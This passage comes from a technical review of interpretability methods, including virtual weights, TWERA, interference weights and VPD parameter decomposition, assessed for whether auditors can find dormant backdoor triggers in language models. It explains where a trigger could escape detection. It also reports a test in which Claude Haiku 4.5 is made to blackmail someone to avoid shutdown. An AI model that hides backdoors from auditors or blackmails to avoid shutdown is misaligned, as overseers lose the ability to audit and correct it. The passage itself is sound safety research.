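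Even a detector with an AUROC close to 1 can raise many false alarms if triggers are rare. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that an operator could, for example, set the threshold to flag 5% of trusted inputs. If one prompt in a million contained a trigger, that threshold would flag about 50,000 ordinary prompts for every triggered one. Their detector also takes more compute per prompt than activation-based detectors, so they propose running a less compute-intensive detector first and using theirs only on the prompts it flags.

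A monitor like this gives its first warning when someone uses the trigger. Researchers can then explain the flagged run and test their explanation with interventions, and local explanations work reasonably well in this case. Before that, ordinary runs may contain traces of a planted behavior, but explaining them can't show that a model has no trigger. An auditor who wants that assurance before release needs other evidence, such as the weights, which contain the mechanism whether or not it is active.

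## Can the connections between features be read without running the model?

A network's weights are the same for every input. If researchers can calculate from the weights how strongly one feature drives another, the results don't depend on any particular run, and they can include connections that no ordinary input uses. The calculation is simple, but it is hard to work out which results matter, because almost every feature has some connection to almost every later one.

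### One number for each pair of features

A transcoder feature consists mainly of two vectors and a threshold. The encoder vector e determines what the feature responds to, and the decoder vector d is what an active feature adds to the residual stream, in proportion to its activation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used these vectors to split one feature's influence on another into a part that depends on the input and a part that doesn't:

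1. Before its threshold applies, a target feature t receives the inner product eₜ · x, where x is the residual stream at its layer. (An inner product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results.)
2. The stream x is a sum of everything that earlier components have added. If a source feature s in an earlier layer has activation aₛ, its part of that sum is aₛdₛ.
3. The source therefore contributes aₛ(dₛ · eₜ) to the target's input.

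Only aₛ changes from one input to the next. The other factor, dₛ · eₜ, is the virtual weight between the two features. If dₛ is (2, 1) and eₜ is (0.5, −0.2), the virtual weight is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. When the source has an activation of 3, the target receives 2.4 from it. When the source is inactive, the target receives nothing from it, but the virtual weight can still be calculated from dₛ and eₜ.

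A feature in a cross-layer transcoder has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues add up the ones that reach the stream before the target reads it, from the source's layer ℓₛ to the layer just before the target's layer ℓₜ:

V(s→t) = (dₛ at layer ℓₛ + … + dₛ at layer ℓₜ − 1) · eₜ

This number is exact for the replacement model, but for the original model it is only as accurate as the transcoder. Normalization also complicates the reading, because most transformers rescale the stream before each layer by an amount that depends on the input. But at any one position, the rescaling is the same for every source that feeds a given target, so it doesn't change the sources' relative importance.

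Sparse autoencoders don't allow such a clean split, because they leave the MLPs in place.

### Why attention doesn't reduce to a fixed number

A source can also influence a target at a later position in the text, through an attention head. In that case the contribution is

α · aₛ · (W_OV dₛ · eₜ)

where W_OV is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies, and α is the share of its attention that the head gives to the source's position. The part in brackets is the same on every input. But α depends on the content of both positions and on all the other positions competing for the head's attention, so nobody can know it without running the model. If the information passes through several heads in a row, their values of α multiply.

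Virtual weights therefore describe only the direct connections between features at one position, so they can miss how a model recognizes a trigger that consists of several tokens. In Gaperon-8B, for example, attention heads in the early layers assembled the Latin trigger phrase from its nine tokens, and a map without attention would omit that step.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn from the fixed part. They picked features of GPT-2 Small at random and tried to work out what activated them without seeing the text, using only the activations on that text and calculations from the weights. One calculation was the inner product of a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one early feature, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Eastern European surnames.

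In one of these tests, the strongest connections led back from the unknown feature to features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening parenthesis. The researchers guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations. When they looked at the text, they found examples like "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They inferred much of the feature's meaning from the weights, but they used activations from particular runs to choose which connections to follow.

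### Interference

Without a run to narrow the search, there are too many connections to read. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which makes hundreds of trillions of pairs. In most pairs, the two features have nothing to do with each other, yet the virtual weight between them is not zero.

Unrelated features can appear connected because the model has more features than perpendicular directions to represent them. Two vectors have an inner product of zero only if they are perpendicular, and a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions has room for only a few thousand mutually perpendicular directions. Similarly, if three features have to share a plane, placing their unit vectors 120 degrees apart gives every pair an inner product of −0.5, even if the features are unrelated. A model can tolerate these unwanted connections as long as the features involved are seldom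 active together.

An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior and exists because features share limited space. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe interference as a central issue in moving from explaining single examples to explaining a model in general. They say they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid it. In a graph of one run, inactive sources contribute nothing, so most of the interference disappears.

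Ameisen and colleagues found a feature in their 18-layer model that promotes the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights connect it to features with no obvious relation to games. They also checked the connections of 1,000 features, counting a connection as in use if both features were active together somewhere in about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion were never in use. The researchers think this suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because their sample could have left out tokens on which those connections matter.

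### Weighting connections by data

One way to reduce interference is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often it has a chance to act. Ameisen and colleagues describe two versions. For a source i and a target j, with E standing for the average over all the tokens in a dataset, they are

ERA = V(i→j) · E[aᵢ, counted only where aⱼ > 0]

TWERA = V(i→j) · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Expected residual attribution (ERA) is roughly what one would get by averaging the direct part of each edge over attribution graphs for every token in the dataset. Target-weighted ERA (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens on which the target feature is strongly active, because weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning.

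Sorting the game feature's connections by TWERA moved many of the unrelated features down the list and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee. But some connections with very small virtual weights also rose to the top because the two features were often active together, so the ranking depends heavily on the data as well as the weights.

TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If one feature reliably keeps another from activating, the two are almost never active together, so the better the inhibition works, the lower the connection's score. Such a filter can miss connections like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for well-known people suppress features for being unable to answer.

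Even so, TWERA can help predict what a model will do on a new prompt. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner compare two features that are both active when a Claude model reads a question about the color of grass. Both respond to mentions of green in computer code, and both promote words related to green. According to TWERA, feature A connects mainly to features for hexadecimal color codes, while feature B's main connections include a feature for saying the word "green". Suppressing B changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing A had no effect. A's connections suggested that it should matter when the model is asked for a color code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

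They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature per group affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to affect the answer. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the correct feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information given about each feature | Average score |
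|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Text that activates it most, plus its TWERA-ranked connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The ranking was little better than chance when it was based only on the usual examples of activating text. Adding the connections improved it, but ten groups is a small sample and the researchers present the work as preliminary.

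The researchers also tried the approach on features related to desperation, using a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognizes the test and refuses to take part. Only one candidate feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and only that feature made the model resort to blackmail when the researchers strengthened it.

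### Two-digit addition

Interference also becomes manageable if researchers study only a narrow set of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on 10,000 addition prompts, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They kept the features that were active on at least 10 of these prompts and examined the virtual weights between them. Most of these connections made sense.

In the resulting circuit, some features detect one of the two numbers, or just its last digit. These connect to lookup table features, which respond to a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. Lookup table features connect to features for properties of the sum, such as ending in 5. A parallel set of features tracks the approximate size of the numbers, and the two sets together determine the answer. A graph of 36 + 59 shows the lookup table feature for 6 and 9. The general circuit also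 shows that the features for answers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup table feature for 7 and 8, which 36 + 59 doesn't use.

The researchers could also explain why the lookup stage has to exist. Suppose a feature's input is simply one amount for the first number plus another amount for the second, g(a, b) = u(a) + v(b). Then

g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4)

If a feature adds one contribution from each number and is active when the total exceeds a threshold, it can't respond only to pairs that sum to 5. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 use the same four contributions as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature also responds to a pair that sums to 4 or 6. No feature can therefore detect a sum of 5 in one step from separate information about the two numbers.

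This addition study is about as close as anyone has come to reading a general mechanism from the virtual weights of a deployed language model. It worked partly because the researchers could run every problem in the set. Running them all also exposed mistakes they had made when interpreting features from ordinary text, such as taking a lookup feature for 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5. Restricting the analysis to these problems removed noise, but it would also leave a backdoor out of the circuit. If the model gave wrong sums whenever a certain word came before the problem, any feature that detected the word would be missing, because none of the 10,000 prompts would contain it.

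Few other subjects have such clear boundaries. Ameisen and colleagues had some success with refusals, where features for harmful requests in general receive input from features for specific kinds of harm, but they mostly found the global connections rather hard to understand.

### Every connection in a tiny model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied interference directly in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* by training a transformer small enough to examine completely. It has one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, about 2.9 million parameters and no normalization. Because it has only one layer, it has no chains of attention heads. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to imitate the transformer's MLP, then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs, including those that pass through attention or determine where the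 model attends. There were about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of original parameters.

One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The model has read as far as "IN" and correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to an output leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. A badly chosen feature can't be the cause, because both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens.

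The model gets the right answer, "E", by adding the scores from three paths that would each give a wrong answer alone. The direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". "E" is the only token that scores fairly high on all three, so it has the highest total.

Turner and colleagues use two measures to identify weights like the one from "IN" to "utions". The first is effectiveness, which estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that leads directly to output j, it is

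effectiveness = ½ w² · E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the activation of the source and pⱼ is the probability the model gives to j. A large weight has little effect if its target is never a plausible next token. With s equal to 1, a weight of 3 toward a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045. A weight of only 1 toward a token with a probability of 10% has an effectiveness of 0.045, which is 10,000 times greater. The effectiveness of the weight from "IN" to "utions" is about 1,000 times lower than that of the token's most effective weights.

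The second measure, helpfulness, is the average amount by which the model's loss rises when someone removes the weight. For a weight that leads directly to output j, this is

helpfulness = E[log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if j is the correct next token)]

Since "utions" is never correct after "IN", the second term never applies. The first term is negative whenever s and w are positive, so removing the weight always improves the prediction slightly. Effectiveness can't show this, because it measures the size of an effect, not whether it improves the prediction. But helpfulness takes far more computation for weights that don't lead directly to an output, and establishing its sign takes a lot of data, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

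The size of a virtual weight did not reliably predict either measure. The largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text were useful and led to pieces of Chinese characters. But for a feature that responds mainly to the ends of French words, the largest weights led to Arabic-script tokens and were useless or harmful.

A single weight can also mislead when read alone, because other inputs to the feature may cancel it out. One feature is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, regardless of what is written there. These weights have very little effect because attention supplies nearly the opposite amount. Attention also pushes the feature toward activating on any white space in code, and negative weights from other kinds of white space stop it everywhere except at line breaks. Turner and colleagues' effectiveness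 measure ranked these negative weights highly because it recalculates the feature's activation without each weight, which reveals inhibition that ERA and TWERA would miss.

Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and removing the least effective ones had little effect on the loss. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss on new text by about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). The trained model's loss is 3.38 nats per token, compared with 8.32 for random guessing, so the increase is about 0.2% of the model's improvement over random guessing. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats.

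The remaining weights are still far too many to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is almost three times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping 99% would take about 45 million. They conclude that identifying interference is "necessary but not sufficient" for reading general circuits, and that researchers also need better units than these tokens and features. Parameter decomposition, which splits the model's own weights into simpler parts, is one attempt to find better units.

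### A connection whose source never fires

ERA, TWERA, effectiveness and helpfulness all depend on the activation of the source feature. If the source never fires in the data, ERA, effectiveness and helpfulness are exactly zero, however large the virtual weight is. TWERA is also zero, or undefined if the target never fires either. The formulas therefore imply that a filter based on any of these measures would discard a dormant trigger circuit along with the noise, though the papers don't test this.

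For example, suppose the source is the ReLU unit in the earlier function f(x, t) = x + 10·max(0, t − 0.9). Its activation is 0 on ordinary inputs (x = 0.5, t = 0) and 0.1 on inputs with the cue (x = 0.5, t = 1). The virtual weight is 10. The table compares a target that is always active, and whose activation is f, with one that is active only when the cue is present.

| Share of inputs with the cue | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA, target always active | TWERA, target active only with the cue |
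|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 0 | Undefined (0/0) |
| One in a million | 10 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 1 |

A few triggered inputs in the data can be enough for TWERA to reveal the connection if the target is as rare as the source. ERA averages over all inputs, so the connection almost disappears even when the trigger is in the data. If the data contains no triggered inputs, neither measure reveals the connection.

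This can also happen with common sources. Suppose a target has a threshold of 1, and two common features each contribute 0.6 to it. If the two are never active at the same position in the data, the target never activates, so both connections have an ERA of zero. Their effectiveness is also zero, because removing either weight leaves the target inactive. But any input that combined the two features at one position would activate it.

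In the tiny model, 15.9 million virtual weights, or about 5%, had an effectiveness of exactly zero over roughly half a billion tokens. If that model had a dormant trigger circuit, connections in the circuit would be in this group, and pruning by effectiveness would remove them first. Removing them wouldn't raise the loss on ordinary text, because ordinary text doesn't use them.

Whether a weight counts as interference therefore depends on the data used to measure its helpfulness. An attacker using the poisoned training data would find that the trigger's connections are among the most useful for producing the planted behavior, while an auditor with only clean data would find that they do nothing.

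### Testing a connection by activating its source

An auditor can look for a source feature's connections before the data activates it. WeightLens, which Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) present in *Circuit Insights*, looks for important connections in the weights and then tests them with its own inputs. They designed it partly because TWERA's results depend on the choice of dataset.

To describe a feature, WeightLens first finds tokens whose direct connections to it are unusually strong, at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations above the average, depending on the model. It then finds earlier features with unusually strong connections to it and adds the tokens that describe them. Finally, it runs the model on each candidate token alone and keeps the ones that activate the feature.

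The last step removes a lot of noise. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responds to the word "all", but the tokens with the strongest direct connections to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it when the model runs. The feature's connection to an earlier feature that also responds to "all" is real and also appears in attribution graphs.

WeightLens produced descriptions for 58.8% of the transcoder features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In tests on Gemma, the descriptions identified text that would activate the feature about as well as descriptions based on large datasets, or better. They were worse at covering everything else that activated it.

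Most of the features without descriptions depend on context. Another Gemma feature responds to code for drawing plots and has a strong connection from an earlier feature for words like "plots" and "plotted". Those words alone don't activate the code feature, so they fail the test, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues can't tell from the weights whether the connection matters.

A single rare token used as a trigger could pass this test even if it appeared in no dataset, which is an advantage over ERA and TWERA. A phrase like "Quartz ledger:" would probably fail, because a feature that detects the whole phrase shouldn't respond to any one of its tokens alone. There are also far too many phrases to test them all.

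### What would tell a trigger from noise?

A better filter would check whether any real input could activate the source when the target is able to respond, and whether competing contributions would then outweigh the effect. Forcing the source to activate inside the model tests only the competing contributions. The weight from "IN" to "utions" would fail this test because other paths outweigh it. But a weight between two features that never occur together could pass and still be harmless if no input can activate both.

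The results from the tiny model show that the size of a connection isn't enough to distinguish a backdoor from interference. It might be more useful to check whether several connections fit together. A backdoor needs a route from particular tokens to something that detects them, and from there to a particular behavior. Interference could produce one strong connection, but it is less likely to produce a complete route in which each step makes sense. Nobody in these studies has tested this idea on a planted trigger. A backdoor that reuses ordinary components, as the language triggers in Gaperon partly do, might also have a route that looks normal at most steps.

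Any such filter also depends on the trigger having a feature, but an unfamiliar trigger may end up in the transcoder's error instead. Turner and colleagues add that error back to the model's outputs but leave it out of their scores, so a mechanism in the error would have no virtual weights to examine.

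## Can the weights be split into parts whose descriptions hold across inputs?

Virtual weights connect the features of a transcoder, which is a separate model, so they can't describe anything the transcoder didn't learn. Parameter decomposition instead writes the model's own weights as a sum of simple parts, few of which the model needs on any one input. Because the parts add up to the original weights, the sum must contain every mechanism in the model, even those that no ordinary input activates, though recognizing those mechanisms is much harder than knowing they are there.

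### What makes a good split

There are endless ways to write a set of numbers as a sum, and most of them reveal nothing about how a model works. Researchers therefore look for parts that meet four conditions:

- The parts add up to the model's weights.
- On any one input, the model needs only a few of the parts to produce its output.
- On that input, researchers can remove the other parts in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
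- Each part is as simple as possible. Otherwise, the whole model could count as a single part.

The rule about removing parts in any combination is the strictest. Suppose part A adds 3 to a score on some input and part B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that only removes them together might treat both as unnecessary. But removing either one alone changes the score by 3, so both are necessary under the stricter rule.

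Methods for finding such parts have changed quickly. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from early 2025, estimated how much each part mattered on an input and kept only the most important ones. Each part was as large as the whole model, so the method needed a lot of memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from later that year, used smaller parts. It trained a network to predict which parts mattered and tested the predictions by removing random amounts of the others. Christensen and Smith (2025) extended it to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) also searches for the removals that do the most damage.

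### How VPD works

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced VPD and applied it to a whole language model. They write each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. Given an activation vector x, it computes the inner product v · x and outputs that multiple of u. If v is (1, −1), u is (2, 0) and x is (3, 1), the inner product is 2 and the output is (4, 0). So v determines which input direction the subcomponent responds to, and u determines the direction of its output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so mechanisms that share a limited number of dimensions can still have separate subcomponents. The leftover Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't reproduce, and a training penalty keeps it small.

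A separate network, the causal importance function, takes the model's activations and gives every subcomponent a value g from 0 to 1 at each token position. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that removing any amount of it should make no difference. To test these values, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can take any value, and if g is 0.4, it can take any value from 0.4 to 1. The leftover always has a g of 0. The researchers then run the model with the masked weights and measure how far its output probabilities move from the original ones, using the KL divergence, which is zero if they are identical.

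Nobody can test every combination of masks, so the researchers choose some values of r at random and use gradients to search for others that make the divergence as large as possible. They search because random masks seldom come close to the worst case. When they trained without the search, they could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

Training also penalizes high importance values, so that the model needs few subcomponents at each position. An extra term makes the penalty for one subcomponent that is important on half of all tokens larger than the combined penalty for two that are each important on a quarter. This favors separating unrelated mechanisms that happen to fit into the same rank-one matrix.

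### A language model in 10,000 parts

The study's model has four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. VPD split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which only 9,972 were important often enough to count as in use. On average, 205 were important at each token position.

The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents present and the leftover always removed. The last column gives the share of its original training that the full model needed to predict text equally well.

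| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random amounts of the unimportant subcomponents removed | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The important subcomponents alone therefore perform like a model with much less training. The results are worse when an adversary chooses what to remove. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.84 after 80 steps, and 40.2 after 320. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents are essential to the output. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the any-combination rule as "only partially satisfied".

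Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. With each method's usual training, VPD raised the loss less for the same number of active parts. This comparison gives VPD an advantage because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on the output of each layer. When they trained transcoders on the final output too, some did better than VPD, but only under the conditions used in their training.

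| Method | Rise in loss, same conditions as in training | Rise in loss, other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the model's original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations that include earlier transcoders' errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders seem to have learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors instead of imitating each MLP. VPD is more stable partly because its training already includes many patterns of removal.

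VPD also doesn't produce ever narrower parts as more become available. When the researchers made eight times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count), whereas transcoders used nearly all the extra features available to them. A transcoder can dedicate a feature to memorizing a common input, as Olah's toy model did, but VPD's masks can switch such a part on for other inputs, where it would distort the output.

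VPD also splits the attention layers, which a transcoder does not. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together make several heads attend to recent tokens, and each is important on more than 96% of tokens. Removing the interaction between them removes that behavior from all of those heads.

### One prediction traced through the parts

The model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction, with and without an adversary choosing the masks. They needed 150 subcomponents with the adversary, but only six when they used the importance values alone as masks.

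| Circuit | Probability of "her", importance values as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents form two paths. One uses attention in the last layer to carry the information that the princess is female to the position of "lost". The other detects the verb "lost" and raises the probability of a pronoun. The full model uses the gender path, since removing that path's last subcomponent changes the model's top prediction to "his".

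But the small circuit gives "her" a higher probability than the original model does. It leaves out the parts that favor other words and whatever normally suppresses those parts. Someone who saw only the first two columns could conclude that the six subcomponents are the only important ones. Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem probably affects much of the research that finds circuits by masking without an adversary. Even their larger circuit is incomplete, since adversarial masks lower its probability of "her" below the original model's.

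They repeated the study with "The prince lost his crown". The adversarial circuit had 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the princess circuit at the same positions. The small princess circuit also worked on "The lady lost her crown", but the small prince circuit incorrectly produced "his" on the princess prompt. A circuit's performance on its own prompt therefore doesn't show whether it will work on a similar one.

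The researchers also edited the model by hand. They found a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but mostly inactive on other colons. They replaced its output with a direction that favors the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. This worked, with some side effects on other text. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did better. Fine-tuning on 10 examples caused less disruption near the emoticons but not across the whole dataset. The researchers chose the task because it looked easy, so the result shows that such an edit is possible, not that it is usually the best method.

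### A graph of influence is not an algorithm

The vectors u and v in a subcomponent are the same for every input, but its importance and its effect on later layers can change. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore don't regard their graph of the princess prompt as a full explanation. The graph shows how strongly each subcomponent influenced others in one run, but nobody could compute the model's output from it alone.

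The earlier two-variable example had the same problem, because the slopes at (0.5, 1) left out the threshold. To predict the output for another input, a reader needs the rule that combines the contributions, and a list of past contributions doesn't include it.

A full explanation would state those rules for the whole model, as a program does. Bushnaq and colleagues did a preliminary study of how subcomponents interact in the model's neurons. They found signs that the interactions may be simpler than in the worst case, but they consider the evidence far from definitive.

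### Adding up explanations of single inputs

The strict rule about removals is meant to solve a problem shared by every method based on single runs, how to combine many local explanations into a general one. Bushnaq and colleagues explain why a weaker rule would fail. For each input in a dataset, someone could invent a part that produces the right output on that input and call it unimportant on all others. They could then add one more part, unimportant on every input, to make the sum equal the model's weights. Each invented part alone would give the correct output on its input, but the parts together would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model works.

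The any-combination rule excludes this case. Let S₁ be the set of parts that the model needs on input x₁, and S₂ the set it needs on x₂. On x₁, the researchers are free to keep or remove every part outside S₁, so they can choose to keep the ones in S₂. The same reasoning applies to x₂, which gives

f(x₁ | S₁ and S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁)

f(x₂ | S₁ and S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂)

where f(x | S) is the output on x when only the parts in S are present. The two explanations therefore remain correct when someone combines them. Repeating the step could extend them to a whole task and eventually to the whole dataset. In the lookup table, by contrast, keeping the part invented for x₂ would disrupt the output on x₁.

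The argument is sound if the rule holds, but in the measurements it holds only roughly. It is also unclear how strictly the rule should hold. Suppose 1,000 inactive mechanisms each add 0.01 or −0.01 to a score at random. Together they typically shift the score by about 0.3. An adversary who removed only the negative contributions would shift it by about 5, even though the model isn't really using any of these mechanisms.

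Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to count such cases as failures. When evaluating a split, they make the adversary use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts, so it has to find flaws that affect many inputs. They suggest that a split is robust enough if it survives the removals people would realistically make, on the inputs they care about. This standard is sensible for editing a model, but an auditor looking for a trigger doesn't know which inputs to care about.

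### A mechanism that no input in the dataset activates

In VPD, an adversary chooses what to remove, but the inputs come from a dataset of ordinary text. Bushnaq and colleagues don't discuss mechanisms that are dormant on the whole dataset, but their definitions imply what would happen to such a mechanism.

The last layer of the earlier function f(x, t) = x + 10·max(0, t − 0.9) multiplies x by 1 and the ReLU unit by 10, so its weights are (1, 10). Suppose t is below 0.9 throughout the dataset, so the unit outputs zero on every input in it. The table shows three ways to split the weights.

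| Part needed on the dataset | Part not needed | Output of the needed part at (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 10) | 0.5 |
| (1, 10) | None | 1.5 |
| (1, −100) | (0, 110) | −9.5 |

The true output at (0.5, 1) is 1.5. All three splits add up to exactly (1, 10). They all give the right output on every input in the dataset, whatever the adversary removes, because the weights on which they differ always multiply a zero. Their importance penalties are also equal, so VPD's training objective has the same value for all three. The part that explains ordinary behavior could therefore omit the trigger's effect, include it, or get it badly wrong.

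Combining the explanations doesn't help, because pooling the parts needed on each input gives a model that matches the original on the dataset, and each row of the table already does that.

Christensen and Smith ran into a related problem when they split the weights of GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and one about Tiger Woods. They warn that a decomposition over so few examples can put invented mechanisms into parts of the weights that the examples don't use. To prevent this, they replaced only a random selection of layers at a time, so that invented mechanisms would clash with the original layers. More data also helps, because an invented mechanism would disrupt the output on other examples. Neither remedy constrains weights that don't affect the output on any of the data.

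VPD still has an advantage over transcoders because its parts must add up to the network's weights. A transcoder trained without the trigger may contain nothing that corresponds to the dormant mechanism. In VPD, the mechanism's weights must be in the subcomponents needed on the dataset, in the unneeded ones, or in the leftover. In the first row of the table, an auditor who looked at the unneeded part would see the 10 immediately.

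In the language model, that auditor would have nearly 29,000 little-used subcomponents to check, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't report what these contain. Many may just be spare capacity. They generated labels for only the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents, because the rest are active too rarely to label reliably. The leftover is small, typically about 0.0015 per weight, but a backdoor made of many tiny changes might fit into it.

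Even a trigger that appears in the dataset could be hard to notice. A subcomponent counts as in use if its average importance is above one in a million. A subcomponent that the model needed at only one token in every two million would fall below that cutoff, even though the roughly 13 billion tokens used in training would have included about 6,500 such tokens.

Bushnaq and colleagues come closest to addressing this issue when they suggest using a narrower dataset to save computation and note that this "would not surface all the model's subcomponents". Their full dataset does not surface all of them either.

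### Tying the parts to activation features

A newer method scales better but lacks that advantage. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) pairs each rank-one part of a weight matrix with an activation feature that switches it on or off. It trains the parts to reproduce that matrix's output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

Cao and colleagues tested this on single matrices from three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. A language model read five texts, four of which activated the same part, and tried to pick the odd one out. On Qwen, it succeeded 57% of the time with parts from the new method and 22% with parts from VPD, compared with 20% for guessing. VPD may have been at a disadvantage, because Cao and colleagues list the same sparsity setting for it in all three models, and Bushnaq and colleagues say this setting often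 needs tuning.

Cao and colleagues dropped both the requirement that the parts add up to the weights and the tests that remove unimportant parts, because these had mixed or negative effects on their results. Their parts only have to reproduce a matrix's output on the training data. In the example above, (1, 0) alone would be a perfect solution, and the 10 would not have to appear in any part.

### Training models with few weights

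Splitting a finished model might be unnecessary if training produced simple weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed everything a model didn't need for certain simple tasks. The remaining circuits often contained neurons that matched natural concepts, with a few understandable connections between them.

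*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* says that having so few connections also rules out interference weights. A summary also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes the team's circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent", but "global" here means that a circuit covers a task chosen by the researchers. The models are also less capable at a given size, and they are so expensive to train that the team doubts anyone will build frontier models this way.

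*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results but found evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's true computations. The six-part princess circuit shows that a small circuit can perform a task well without working as the full model does. Sparse weights make a circuit easier to read, but researchers still have to check that the model uses it.

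Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing a task by studying one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short program that describes those places. They then let the weight work only where the description applies and calculate

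recovery = 1 − (L_described − L_normal) / (L_removed − L_normal)

where L is the model's loss. If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.340 to 2.350, and restoring it in the described places brings the loss down to 2.341, the recovery is 0.9. A good description needs a recovery of at least 0.75. Restoring the weight everywhere else must recover no more than 0.25, and the description can't apply to more than half of all positions.

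For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters at the words "import" and "from" in Python code. The table shows how many of the nonzero weights they sampled had good descriptions on one new sample of text, and how many had reliably good descriptions across ten.

| Model | Good on one new sample | Reliably good across ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
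| Sparse model from Drori | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from Drori | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

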